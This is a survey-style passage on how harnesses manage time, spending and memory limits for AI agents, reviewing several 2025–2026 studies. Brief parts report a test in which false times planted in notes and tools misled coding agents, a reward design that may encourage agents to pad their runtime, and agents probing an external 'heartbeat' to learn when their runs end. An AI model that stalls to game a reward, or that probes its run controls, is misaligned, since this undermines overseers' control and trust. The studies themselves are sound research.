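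Models are much better at judging how long a finished run took, as long as the conversation contains evidence of time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent how long its finished runs of 23 tasks had lasted. When the agents could see the full conversation, their answers were close. When the researchers removed timestamps, other time cues and the model's hidden reasoning, Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6. Most of the increase for Sol and Astra came from short exam questions. Excluding those, the typical errors were 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable.

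The models evidently work out elapsed time from what they read, such as file dates and the durations that test programs print. Compaction can remove this evidence. *AgentTime* did not test compaction, but an agent whose summary leaves out the start time of a job is in a similar position to the models in this experiment.

The study ran each agent only once per task and requested duration, so the result for any single task may be due to chance, although the averages over hundreds of runs are more reliable. It covers three models from two companies, at maximum reasoning effort and with one wording of the instruction. Only four tasks had requests longer than 8.3 hours, so the results are weak evidence about runs that last for days. Runtimes also depend on how fast the provider serves the model, and the runs used several kinds of access.

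### Whether timestamps and training help

An agent also needs to recognize when its information is out of date. If it read at 1:00 that the training job was running, it should not assume at 4:00 that the job is still running. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* tested this judgment with TicToc, a dataset of 76 scenarios ranging from stock prices to published regulations. Each conversation ends with a question that the assistant could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. The researchers made three versions of every conversation, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question, and asked people which response they would prefer. They kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference.

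The score averages two rates: how often a model called the tool when people wanted a new call, and how often it answered directly when they did not. Guessing gives 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, OpenAI's models and some larger Qwen3 models improved, but none scored above 65%.

When given timestamps, most models called tools more often, whether or not the old answer was still good. They also called tools more in longer conversations, as if more messages meant that more time had passed. The Qwen3 models' written reasoning contained a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases, so these models seem to have largely ignored the timestamps.

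A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little effect. Detailed rules with examples helped the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini considerably but hardly helped most other models. Training small open-weight models on the human preferences produced large gains. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well use timestamps better. A developer should still check that a model's decisions change when the timestamps in its context change.

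Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, trained a model to work within a time limit. They started with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and gave it a tool that returns the elapsed time. They first fine-tuned it on examples in which larger models solved problems under various limits, and then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. The reward had three cases:

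- A late answer earned nothing.
- A wrong answer that arrived on time earned a small fixed amount.
- A correct answer that arrived on time earned that amount, a reward for being correct, and a bonus for using more of the available time.

The bonus was proportional to sin(π/2 × t/T), where t is the time used and T is the limit. It reached 71% of its maximum at half the limit and 99% at nine tenths, so the model had almost nothing to gain from using the last tenth of the time.

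The researchers tested the trained models by giving them 75% of the time they normally took. On competition mathematics problems, the share of answers that arrived on time rose from 30% before training to 53% after it. The share rose from 36% to 52% on graduate-level science questions and from 48% to 56% on easier mathematics problems. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on examples, which raised the shares to 47%, 48% and 56% before any reinforcement learning. Even after training, almost half of the answers were late. The time limits were often only seconds long, so it is uncertain whether the same method would help an agent plan work that takes all night.

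The bonus may also encourage padding, because a model that already has the right answer gets a slightly higher reward by waiting. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suspect that agents learn to control their runtime from training that emphasizes duration instructions. They did not test this, but if they are right, such training could produce both Astra's accuracy and its sleeping. A reward for finishing by the deadline, with no bonus for using up the time, would suit the overnight run better.

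### False times from notes and tools

A wrong date or time can mislead a model that uses it to plan. Li and colleagues tested this in another of their thirteen experiments on coding agents by putting a false date in a note that the agent would read. In one task the agent had to decide whether a security certificate needed renewal, and in the other whether a freeze on software changes was over. The false date changed no decision in 30 runs, because each agent ran the command `date` and used the system's clock.

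When a tool returned a false time, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs. In 15 control runs, the tool returned the true time and the agents used the correct date, which confirms that they took the time from the tool. None of the agents compared the tool's time with a second source, and an agent without a shell would not have one to check.

The agents were therefore sensible about which text to trust, but they trusted tools completely. That is reasonable for the harness's own clock but riskier for a time from a web page or an outside server, which may be wrong by accident or on purpose. In the overnight run, a tool that was three hours fast could lead the agent to stop training at 2:45 to meet a 5:45 deadline. The experiments used one model and five runs per setting, so they do not establish how often agents in general would accept a false time.

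### Supplying the clock, planning and stopping

Li and colleagues recommend that the harness supply the time through a channel the model cannot override, and that time-dependent checks run outside the model. Codex CLI gained a clock of this kind in 2026. *Time-Aware Agents* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the harness adds the current time to the conversation before every model call, or every few calls, and again after compaction. The model can also request the time with a tool.

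Automatic reminders help because a model that has lost track of time may not check the time itself. Codex spaces its reminders by model calls, not minutes. With a reminder every five calls, the model could receive the output of a three-hour command and make several more calls before the next reminder gives the time. A harness for long jobs should report the time and the command's duration whenever a command returns. Those measured durations would also be a better basis for setting the next time limit than the model's own forecasts.

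Codex's reminders are in Coordinated Universal Time, so a deadline such as "6 a.m." needs a time zone. If the harness fails to read the clock, it ends the turn. This prevents the model from acting on a wrong time, but in an unattended run it could leave the rest of the night unused. For the overnight run, retrying the clock a few times and then continuing with a warning would be better, as long as a separate timer still enforces the deadline.

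The model should plan the work because it can judge what to give up. If training is behind schedule at 4:00, it can stop after fewer steps, or finish training and run a shorter test. Ma and colleagues point out that when tools are slow, the number of attempts is roughly the remaining time divided by the time per attempt. With 90 minutes left and a test suite that takes 20, the agent can run the suite four times, so it should look for several bugs between runs instead of testing after every edit.

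Their experiments with text-based games support this. When games responded instantly, an 8-billion-parameter model beat a 32-billion-parameter model in one game because it could make more moves in the same time. When each response took about 50 seconds, the larger model did best in all four games, because both models made roughly the same number of moves and the larger one chose better moves.

The harness should enforce the limits, since the model cannot act while a command is running. For the overnight run, the user could give the model a deadline of 5:45 and set the harness to stop the run at 6:00. At 5:30, the harness would ask the model to save its work and write the report. It would also shorten the limit of any command that would run past 5:30, because the model would receive the request too late if a three-hour command were still running.

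Some developers may prefer not to tell an agent exactly when its run will end. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation of agents that used an external "heartbeat" to find out when their runs would end; the agents are believed to come from internal OpenAI runs. But an agent cannot plan for a deadline it doesn't know, so for an ordinary task the better precaution is to run the final timer where the agent cannot change it.

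When that timer expires, the harness has to stop both the agent and its background processes. AWS recommends cleanup routines for sessions that time out. In the overnight run, the harness should also keep the last saved weights and the logs so the user can continue training in the morning.

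## Budgets for tokens, money and tool calls

A run can use up its money hours before its deadline. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) gives a second-hand account of a case from late 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, and the team found out from a $47,000 bill. A spending cap would have ended the exchange even if nobody had recognized it as a loop.

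To enforce a quota, the harness keeps a running total of what the agent has used and refuses calls that the quota no longer covers. How well this works depends on whether the harness calculates usage before or after each call.

### Counting after a call or reserving before it

The simplest harness adds up token use after each call, using the count in the provider's reply, and blocks further calls once the total reaches the cap. Ye and Tan point out that a call's token use isn't known until the call is over, so this method can't stop a single large call from exceeding the cap. In one of their tests, an agent with a cap of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the harness stopped it.

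Reservation closes this gap. Before each call, the harness works out the most the call could use and sets that amount aside. Afterward, it records the actual use and frees the rest.

Suppose the agent in the overnight run has spent $48.90 of its $50. Sending its 100,000-token conversation to Claude Fable 5 costs $1.00 at full price, and the harness limits the reply to 10,000 tokens, or $0.50. The next call therefore costs at most $1.50.

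- A harness that counts afterward compares $48.90 with $50 and sends the call. If the reply is as long as the limit allows, the total comes to $50.40.
- A harness that reserves compares $50.40 with $50 and refuses. It can also offer a smaller call. Of the remaining $1.10, the input takes $1.00, and the last ten cents buy 2,000 tokens of output, which is enough for a short report.

Reservation sometimes refuses calls that would have stayed within budget. If the reply had been only 1,000 tokens, the total would have been $49.95. Counting afterward is good enough for a single agent that makes small calls, because an overshoot of 40 cents hardly matters. The overshoot can be much larger with parallel calls. If ten sub-agents all check the total at $48.90 and then each make a $1.50 call, the total reaches $63.90.

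Checking a call's maximum cost against the budget does not prevent overspending unless the harness also reserves that amount. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent runtime that treats checking and reserving as separate operations. Suppose the total is $48.90 and two calls that cost at most $0.60 each start at the same moment. Each passes a simple check because it would bring the total to at most $49.50, but together they can bring it to $50.10, which is over the limit. With reservations, the first call raises the committed total to $49.50 and the harness refuses the second.

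The harness needs an upper bound on the cost of every call. For a model call, it can limit the output and estimate the input with a service such as Anthropic's token-counting API, adding a small margin for error. A training job on a rented machine costs money for as long as it runs, so its cost is bounded only if it has a time limit. For a job that costs $2 an hour and has an eight-hour limit, the harness would reserve $16. If the job finishes in seven hours, $2 becomes available again.

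Sometimes the harness cannot determine how much of the budget a call used, for instance because the connection broke after the harness sent the request. Agent libOS frees the reservation only if the call certainly never started. If the call may have started and no better measurement exists, it counts the maximum against the budget. The agent may then have less budget left than it should, but it won't exceed the cap.

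The total also has to persist through a crash. Agent libOS stores its reservations permanently, whereas Docker's agent runtime keeps its budget counters in memory. According to Docker's documentation, the counters reset on restart even if the agent resumes a stored conversation. An agent with a $50 limit that had spent $40 before a crash could then spend another $50.

A harness's total can differ from the provider's bill. Agent libOS counts a model call and its retries as one call, and Zhang warns that its counters do not represent billing or money spent. A developer for whom a difference of a few dollars matters should therefore also set a spending limit with the provider.

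### Charging sub-agents to their parent

If every sub-agent gets a fresh allowance, an agent can multiply its budget by delegating. An agent with $50 that starts five sub-agents with $50 each can spend $300 between them. Agent libOS prevents this by counting each use against the process responsible and all of its ancestors. If a sub-agent's own sub-agent makes a 30-cent call, the runtime adds 30 cents to the totals of the caller, its parent and the main agent, so the main agent's total always includes what its descendants spend.

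Sub-agents can share the parent's budget, as Docker's runtime allows, or have separate allotments. Ye and Tan divide the budget so that the allotments never add up to more than the parent has. They suggest holding back 10% to 15% for coordination and surprises, and returning a finished sub-agent's unused allotment to a common pool.

An agent with $20 left could keep $2 in reserve and give three sub-agents $6 each. If the first finishes after spending $4, its unspent $2 returns to the reserve, and the parent can give the resulting $4 to a sub-agent that needs more. A single shared budget avoids this bookkeeping, but one runaway sub-agent can spend all of it.

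Ye and Tan tested allotments on 50 research topics with a team of three agents. The allotments never exceeded the total, but the overshoot from 40,000 to 56,000 tokens happened in the same experiment because the harness counted tokens only after each call. To cap actual use, the harness would also have had to reserve tokens before each call.

### What happens to the work at the cap

A hard cap limits spending but can leave the user with no results. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents between 2.6 and 5.6 million items to process, such as product listings, far too many to put to a large model one by one. Each agent had ten hours and 5 million tokens to build a method that used fewer tokens, for instance by training a small model, and to write all the answers to a file. It could check its remaining time and tokens at any point.

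The harness stopped 21 of the 60 runs at the token cap, and in 8 of those the agent had not delivered the required file. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned that it should monitor the budget, then started a script that sent thousands of requests to the model one after another. The script used up the tokens soon afterward, during a tool call, when the model could not react. A harness could treat such a script like a sub-agent and give it a token allotment.

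Sonthalia and colleagues removed the cutoff and repeated the 21 runs. Some results improved a lot, such as Opus 5's average score for detecting AI-written text, which rose from 0.713 to 0.929 (guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1). But 47 of the 60 runs still did clearly worse than the same model answering item by item, down from 48, so the budget wasn't the main problem for most runs.

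An agent can also waste a budget by leaving it unused. A Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agent opened the input file with a tool that showed only the first 49 lines, along with a warning that the output was incomplete. The agent still concluded that there were 49 items, answered those and stopped with about 4.95 million tokens left.

A harness can reduce the damage by prompting the model for results before the money runs out. The harness in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) updates the model each time it uses another tenth of its budget and, at nine tenths, instructs it to finish. If the model runs out anyway, the harness submits its latest output, which may not be its best but is better than an empty file. In the overnight run, the instruction would come at $45, leaving $5 for three calls of up to $1.50 each, enough to collect the results and write the report.

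Another option is to pause. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes an enforced cap for sessions on Anthropic's hosted agent service. The cap covers the token costs of every thread in the session, and when spending reaches it, the session pauses until the developer raises or removes the cap. This preserves the work, but a session that pauses overnight may stay idle until morning.

Limits can save a lot of money without much loss of quality. Ye and Tan gave 70 programming problems to a pair of agents, one writing code and the other testing it and asking for revisions. In one condition, the pair had a cap of 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds and regular notices about what was left. In the other, it had up to six rounds and no token cap.

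The limited pair used 3,461 tokens per problem on average, compared with 34,606, and solved 37 problems instead of 42. The difference in problems solved could be due to chance. The token savings must have come from the limit on rounds and the notices. The token cap can't have produced them, because the limited runs varied so little that none can have come near 50,000 tokens.

### Predicting what the rest of a task will cost

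Foster contrasts the resource limits that operating systems impose with the resource budgets that agents need. A limit only stops the work when it is reached. To plan within a budget, a model has to estimate how much of it the rest of the task will use.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this. An agent first performs a task without a budget while the researchers record each turn and the resources it uses. They then replay the recording. At every turn except the last, they show the same model the conversation and resource use so far, along with a total budget. The model has to predict a range for what the rest of the task will use, or answer "impossible" if it predicts that the agent can no longer succeed within the budget. Because the model makes these estimates during the replay, the resources it uses to make them don't count toward the task's total.

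For runs that succeeded, the score of a prediction is

score = max(0, 1 − (high − low) / actual) if low ≤ actual ≤ high, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the rest of the task actually took 10,000 tokens:

| Prediction | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 to 12,000 | 0.6 | The range is 40% as wide as the actual amount |
| 9,500 to 10,500 | 0.9 | The range is 10% as wide |
| 5,000 to 15,000 | 0 | The range is as wide as the actual amount |
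| 10,100 to 10,300 | 0 | The range misses by 100 tokens |
| "Impossible" | 0 | The run succeeded |

This scoring is strict, since an estimate that narrowly misses scores no better than one that is far off. It also treats overestimates and underestimates alike, although an agent that guesses too low may run out of money.

Lin and colleagues tested five models in four environments: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, questions that require searching, real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench, and a simulated warehouse business with limits on money, time and storage. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, incorrect predictions were more often too low than too high.

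The models were also slow to recognize failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after the agent had used 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Seeing more of a run did not always improve the predictions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgments of whether Sokoban puzzles were still solvable were much better over the whole run than at the first turn, while Qwen3-235B's judgments on software bugs got worse.

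Doing a task well and estimating the resources it will use seem to be partly separate skills. On the search questions, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded most often (75.8%, versus 71.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6), but fewer of its estimated ranges contained the actual amount (23.1%, versus 36.5% for Sonnet).

It is less clear how separate these skills are in general. The paper gives a correlation of about 0.35 for three different pairs of measures. When the correlations are calculated from its results table, only the one between predicting success and giving accurate ranges is close to that, at 0.33. Task success correlates at about 0.45 with each of those two measures, so the skills are more closely related than the paper suggests. The 0.45 figure is based on only 15 combinations, because the warehouse has no success rate.

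Training helped more with judging feasibility than with estimating amounts. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on easier Sokoban puzzles. After it learned from examples, its accuracy at judging whether the agent could still finish rose from 25.5% to about 90%. The share of its estimated ranges that contained the actual amount rose from 10.5% to only 47%, even after reinforcement learning.

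Coverage can exceed 47%. When the model was trained to give very wide ranges, about 90% or more of them contained the actual amount, but the middle of the range was typically off by about 170%. The same method also reached 56.7% on search questions and 78.5% on warehouse costs. The skill transferred poorly, and models kept only 17% to 36% of their score on a different task.

These results may not apply to a run like the overnight one, because the budgets were only 2,500 tokens for Sokoban and 3,500 for the search questions, and the models ran with little or no reasoning. Newer models that reason at length may estimate better, but the study doesn't show that they do.

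Simple arithmetic is a useful alternative. For the warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the models' predictions with a formula that multiplies average use per turn by the number of turns left. The models usually predicted storage use better, but the formula was often just as good for money. A harness that knows roughly how many steps remain can do this calculation without using tokens, but it should allow for the growing conversation, which makes later turns more expensive.

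### Stopping runs that will probably fail

Even imperfect predictions can save money. Lin and colleagues calculated what would happen if a harness ended each run as soon as the model answered "impossible". Depending on the model, this would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The results differed even more between environments:

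| Environment | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms, as a share of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Search questions | 0% to 19% | 0% to 1.2% |
| Sokoban | 11% to 48% | 0% to 1.5% |
| Software bugs | 7% to 51% | None |
| Warehouse | 42% to 91% | 3.9% to 14.8% |

The warehouse produced 545 of the 562 false alarms and the largest savings. Its failures were also artificial, since the researchers made them by pairing a recorded run with a target or budget it did not meet. The software bugs are better evidence about coding agents. On those, the method saved up to half of the wasted tokens with no false alarms, although each model had only 18 to 40 failed runs.

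The calculation leaves out the cost of the predictions. In the overnight run, each prediction would cost about a dollar, so the agent could afford only a few.

Frequent checks also give a harness more chances to stop a healthy run. If each check has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a harness that stops at the first alarm will end 64% of healthy runs within 50 checks. A harness for long runs should therefore not end the work the first time the model answers "impossible". It could ask again a few turns later, or have the model save its results and propose a plan that uses less of the budget.

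### Why token estimates are too low and time estimates too high

A model can underestimate the tokens a task will take while overestimating the time, so the optimism in *BAGEN* doesn't necessarily conflict with *AgentTime*, where Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that models usually expected tasks to take longer than they did. For example, a model might expect a task to take 5,000 tokens and ten minutes, but use 15,000 tokens. At 65 tokens a second, it would write them in under four minutes.

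The studies also differed in when they asked for estimates. *AgentTime* asked for a forecast before the work began, while *BAGEN* asked at every turn about what remained. Timing can matter a great deal. In Garikaparthi's experiments, GPT-4o guessed too high before short tasks and far too low after longer ones. But timing cannot be the whole explanation, because Lin and colleagues found in a pilot study that models also underestimated tokens when asked at the start.

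The models also differed, as *AgentTime* used newer ones at maximum reasoning effort. No experiment has yet collected both estimates from the same model for the same run, which would be the obvious way to separate these explanations. Until one does, developers should check each kind of estimate against past runs instead of applying one correction to both.

### Showing the model what it has left

Instead of relying on the model's own count, the harness can tell it what remains. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, did this with agents that answer hard research questions by searching the web and opening pages. Each tool had a limit on its number of calls. After every tool result, the harness added a short note with the number of calls used and remaining. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the question set BrowseComp, the results were:

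| Calls allowed per tool | Remaining calls shown | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |

Liu and colleagues emphasize that the agent with the note did as well with 10 calls as the agent without it did with 100, at 31.3% lower cost. With the same limit of 10 calls, however, the note made the agent use more of its allowance, spend more and answer more questions correctly.

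Without the note, an agent allowed 100 searches made only about 14 on average, and it often stopped because it concluded that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck. With the note and the same limit, accuracy rose to 14.6%. The gains were only one to three points, but they appeared for all three models on all three question sets. All the models date from 2025.

A fuller system, BATS, also adjusts its plans to the remaining budget and checks each proposed answer. It reached 24.6% on BrowseComp with the same model and a limit of 100. Part of that gain comes from starting new attempts until it has used up its calls. A version that stopped at its first verified answer reached 18.7%.

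Anthropic now offers a similar feature for tokens. According to *Task budgets*, a developer can set a token budget for a whole task, and the model receives a running countdown that it can use to set priorities and finish within the budget. The feature is in beta for several models, including Claude Fable 5. The budget is advisory and does not stop the model, unlike the session cap that Avilla describes.

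The countdown also leaves out repeated input, which the provider charges for on every call. In Anthropic's example, a new tool result of 2,800 tokens counts against the budget, but the earlier messages that the harness resends with each call do not. If an agent with a conversation of 100,000 tokens makes 50 calls that each add 500 new tokens, the countdown falls by 25,000, while the input alone costs at least $50 without caching. An agent could spend the entire allowance for the overnight run while the countdown still showed most of its token budget remaining.

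The prompt in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) counts even less usage, including only the tokens the model writes. It also asks the model to estimate before each step how many tokens the step will take, which gives it regular practice at estimating. If the user's limit is in dollars, the harness should show dollars, so that the budget the model sees runs out at the same time as the limit the harness enforces.

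A countdown might make a model rush or stop too early. The programming experiment by Ye and Tan is compatible with this, since the pair that received notices used on average only 7% of its token cap and solved five fewer problems. But that pair also had fewer rounds, and the difference may be due to chance. A developer can test for rushing by running the same tasks under the same hard cap, with and without the countdown, and comparing the results and the money left over.

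### Deciding whether a check is worth its price

An agent that knows its remaining budget must still decide how to use it. It often has to choose between acting now and first using some of the budget to get more information, for example by running a test. The right choice depends on how much of the budget this would use and how likely the agent is to be wrong without the information.

Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) studied this with a simple game in *Calibrate-Then-Act*. One of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The player can guess a box or first look inside one, but each look multiplies the final prize by a discount factor. The best strategy is to guess as soon as the probability that a particular box holds the prize exceeds the discount factor, and otherwise to look in the most likely box.

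Suppose the boxes have a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of holding the prize. If each look halves the remaining prize, the player should guess at once, which wins 0.6 of the original prize on average, compared with 0.45 for looking first. If each look reduces the remaining prize by a tenth, the player should keep looking until the location is certain, which wins 0.864 on average.

Qwen3-8B, a small model, followed the best strategy in 94% of games when it was given the probabilities and in 23% when it was not. Nobody can find the best strategy without the probabilities, so the low figure isn't evidence of poor reasoning. Even with the probabilities, the model matched the best strategy only 20% of the time when it answered without reasoning first.

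In a more realistic task, the model had to write code to read a data file in an unknown format. It could test its assumptions about the format first or just run the code, and the relative price of the two varied. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model always tested its assumptions first, even when running the code was cheaper. When a second, tiny model gave it probabilities for each format based on the file's name, the main model adapted its choices to the prices. Its behavior changed substantially, but its average reward rose only from 0.259 to 0.268.

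The same reasoning applies to the overnight run. If seven hours of training cost $14 on a rented machine, a $1 trial on a small part of the data saves money on average when it has more than about a 7% chance of catching a fatal mistake. The harness can supply the prices and a record of how often earlier jobs failed. The model can judge whether this training script, which it may have just rewritten, is more likely to fail than usual.

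## Limits on memory and processor use

A harness can calculate the maximum cost of a model call before sending it. The memory a test suite needs is harder to predict because it depends on what the tests do. Unlike money, memory becomes available again when a process ends, so the risk depends on how much an agent's processes use at once. If they need more than the machine has, the operating system has to slow them down or kill a process.

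### How Linux control groups work

Linux limits memory and processor time with control groups, or cgroups, which are sets of processes that share limits. The groups form a tree, in which each group's use also counts toward the limits of the groups above it. A new process starts in the same group as the process that started it. Container software such as Docker gives each container its own group.

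| Setting | What the kernel, the core of the operating system, does |
|---|---|
| `memory.high` (soft limit) | Slows the group's processes and tries to free memory, but does not kill them |
| `memory.max` (hard limit) | Kills one or more of the processes if it cannot free enough memory |
| `cpu.max` | Makes the group wait once it has used its share of processor time |
| `cgroup.freeze` | Pauses every process in the group |
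| `cgroup.kill` | Ends every process in the group, including any that have left their process group |

At the hard limit, the kernel usually kills the process that uses the most memory. In the overnight run, a badly written test could therefore get the training job killed if both share a single 16 GB limit. If the training job has its own group with 11 GB and the tests have one with 4 GB, a test that uses too much memory fails without affecting the training.

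Processor limits do less damage than memory limits because a process can wait for processor time and then continue. They can still cause timeouts. A training segment that takes 10 minutes on four processor cores may take 20 on two, which is the timeout chosen for the overnight run.

### Memory use in 144 coding runs

In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the memory and processor use of coding agents when nothing limits them. They ran Claude Code in containers on 111 software bugs with the model GLM-4.7-Flash, then repeated 33 of the bugs with Claude Haiku 4.5. They recorded both measures once a second.

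Claude Code itself held steady at about 185 MB of memory. Commands such as test suites raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, usually for one or two seconds. Memory use depended much more on the command than on the tool that ran it. With Haiku, 95% of test commands added no more than 518 MB, while the average Git command added 13.5 MB.

The most extreme run, on a medical imaging library, peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times its average of 264 MB. The fastest change in memory use in any run was 2.9 GB within a second.

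Processor use averaged only 13% of one core with Haiku and 8% with GLM, so memory limits how many such agents can share a machine. *AOS-Bench* also found that agents with several tasks at once typically used less than 30% of their four cores while other tasks were waiting. A training job, however, can keep a processor busy for hours.

The peak-to-average ratio of 15.4 comes from the most extreme run. Some runs never exceeded 197 MB, so their peak was close to their average. Zheng and colleagues exaggerate the difference from other cloud programs by comparing the extreme run with typical ratios, such as 2 to 3 for web services. But sampling once a second can miss the top of a short burst, so the true peaks may have been higher. The study also covers only one harness and two small models.

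### Why a single limit fits badly

Suppose a provider runs many agents like the extreme one on a machine with 128 GB. If it reserves 4,060 MB for each, about 32 fit, and on average they use less than 7% of their reserved memory. If it sets each limit near the average of 264 MB, almost 500 fit, but the first large test an agent runs exceeds its limit, and the kernel kills at least one process.

A soft memory limit set near average use avoids an out-of-memory kill but slows the whole container. Zheng and colleagues point out that the harness slows down too, because the kernel cannot distinguish its memory from a test's.

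Sharing memory is attractive because the peaks are short. Zheng and colleagues report that agents are near peak demand less than 2% of the time. If 20 agents each peak 2% of the time, independently, 13 GB is enough for two simultaneous peaks and the ordinary use of the other 18 agents, while 20 separate reservations would take 81 GB. More than two agents peak together only 0.7% of the time, but that adds up to more than three minutes over an eight-hour night, so the provider still needs a plan for those moments.

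A kill can set an agent back. According to Zheng and colleagues, restarting the container and harness takes a large part of a short run, the model's accumulated context is lost, and a new attempt may follow a different path. Whether the context can be saved depends on the design. They describe it as impossible to save, but their harness ran inside the container and so was subject to the same limit. If the harness runs outside the container or saves its transcript to disk, the conversation can survive, although the interrupted command still has to start again.

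The problem is smaller for a user with one agent on one machine. Nobody else needs the memory, so the overall limit can be close to the machine's capacity. Separate groups then mainly determine which process the kernel kills.

### A separate limit for each tool call

AgentCgroup, the system that Zheng and colleagues propose, gives each shell command its own limit. It works in four steps:

1. Before a command, the model may declare how much memory it expects to need, for example by setting a variable to `memory:high` for a test suite or `memory:low` for reading a file.
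2. A small program placed in front of the shell creates a control group for the command and turns the declaration into a soft limit. It also records the command's peak memory and duration.
3. If memory runs short, code inside the kernel delays low-priority commands that ask for more. If that is not enough, it freezes them.
4. If a command still fails, the program adds a message to its error output with the peak memory and a suggestion to attempt less at once. The model can then retry with a smaller job.

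The declaration is only advice, so a wrong estimate doesn't remove the protection. The harness needs no changes because the system intercepts the shell. However, a limit on shell commands doesn't cover memory bursts that happen outside tool calls. With Haiku, 98.5% of the large bursts happened during tool calls, but with GLM only 67.3% did.

The evaluation tested only part of this design. Zheng and colleagues used a prototype and a modified kernel to replay recorded memory use from three sessions at 50 times the original speed. They gave one session high priority and put each session, rather than each command, in its own control group. No model ran during the replay.

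When three sessions with a combined peak demand of 1,233 MB shared 1,100 MB of memory, ordinary Linux killed one of the two low-priority sessions. The prototype slowed those two instead, and all three finished. With 1,300 MB, the prototype reduced the high-priority session's 95th-percentile delay in obtaining memory from 70.97 to 50.14 milliseconds, or 29%. The user's task would not necessarily finish 29% sooner, because obtaining memory is only part of the task.

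These results support giving priority to some sessions when memory is short. They don't show whether models declare their needs accurately or use the error messages well, which is the most original part of the proposal. The replayed sessions also peaked at about 400 MB each, far below the 4 GB burst that motivated the design.

### Deciding what to start

Slowing a command doesn't release the memory it already holds. If several slowed commands each need memory that the others hold, they can all wait for a long time. Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *TenonAgent*, found long stalls when they tested AgentCgroup on a machine with 8 GB of memory. A batch of scientific tasks took 293 minutes with AgentCgroup, 43 minutes with no special control, and 8 minutes with their own system, TenonAgent. They had an interest in the outcome and chose the workload, but the 37-fold difference between the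 two systems is too large to attribute to careful tuning alone.

TenonAgent predicts how much memory a command will need and starts it only if enough is available. If memory runs low anyway, it withholds processor time from containers whose memory use is growing. While an agent waits for its model to respond, TenonAgent can also shut down the agent's container, keep its files on disk and rebuild it for the next command. The conversation is stored outside the container, so the shutdown doesn't erase it.

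Zhang and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and replayed the same workload with 8 GB of memory:

| Version | Time for the batch | Out-of-memory failures |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1,276 seconds | 0 |
| Without the check before each command | 1,489 seconds | 1 |
| Without control of memory growth | 1,841 seconds | 3 |
| Without shutting down idle containers | 1,845 seconds | 2 |

All three parts seem to help, though there are too few failures to rank them. Shutting down a container is safe only if no process in it is still needed, which was true after 93.4% of the actions in one test with live software-engineering agents. In the overnight run, the container has to stay up while it hosts the training job.

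The prediction results support Zheng and colleagues' claim that past use is a poor guide to what an agent will need next, but they also show that a command's text helps predict its memory use. A predictor that only repeated the previous command's memory use caught 49% of the commands that needed more than 1 GB. One that also used the command's text and the task's recent history caught 83%, and 77% of its warnings were correct.

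For some narrow tools, software can calculate an upper bound on memory use before the tool runs. *SkillEffect* (2026) does this for programs that process certain file formats, such as spreadsheets and genetic sequences. All 15 test runs stayed within their bounds of about 80 MB, most of which was a fixed safety reserve. A general test suite can run almost any code, so its memory use would be much harder to bound.

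Control groups require Linux and usually administrator rights. *MemMux* (Muku, 2026) describes an alternative that also works on a Mac and without such rights. MemMux adds up each agent's memory use once a second and delays starting a new agent whose expected peak doesn't fit the budget. If memory use still grows too far, it takes increasingly drastic steps, such as suspending an idle agent. Before killing an agent as a last resort, it saves a record of the agent's uncommitted changes.

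Muku tested MemMux with 12 artificial agents that held about 1.5 GB each on a machine with 15.3 GB. MemMux kept the total just under its 7,500 MB budget by running about five agents at a time. Without it, all 12 ran at once, filled the memory and pushed about 2 GB onto the much slower disk. Muku did not measure which approach finished sooner. Because the artificial agents used a steady amount of memory, the test is weak evidence of how MemMux handles real bursts, many of which could start and end between two samples. Muku acknowledges the sampling problem and says that control groups enforce a limit more strictly where they are available.

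### How container limits change benchmark scores

Memory limits can also change how capable a model appears. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that up to 6% of tasks on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 were initially failing because of container errors. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, Anthropic's setup had treated the resources specified for each task as both a guaranteed minimum and a hard limit. Briefly exceeding that limit could therefore end a run.

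Anthropic compared six settings, from this strict limit to no limit. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports infrastructure errors in 5.8% of tasks at the strict limit, 2.1% at three times the specified resources and 0.5% without a limit. The score was six percentage points higher without a limit than at the strict limit.

Raising the limit from the strict level to three times the specification cut errors by 3.7 points but hardly changed scores. Many of the runs that hit the strict limit would probably have failed anyway. Much of the gain in scores came above three times the specification, where errors fell by only 1.6 points. The extra memory there prevented crashes and also let some approaches work that would otherwise have failed.

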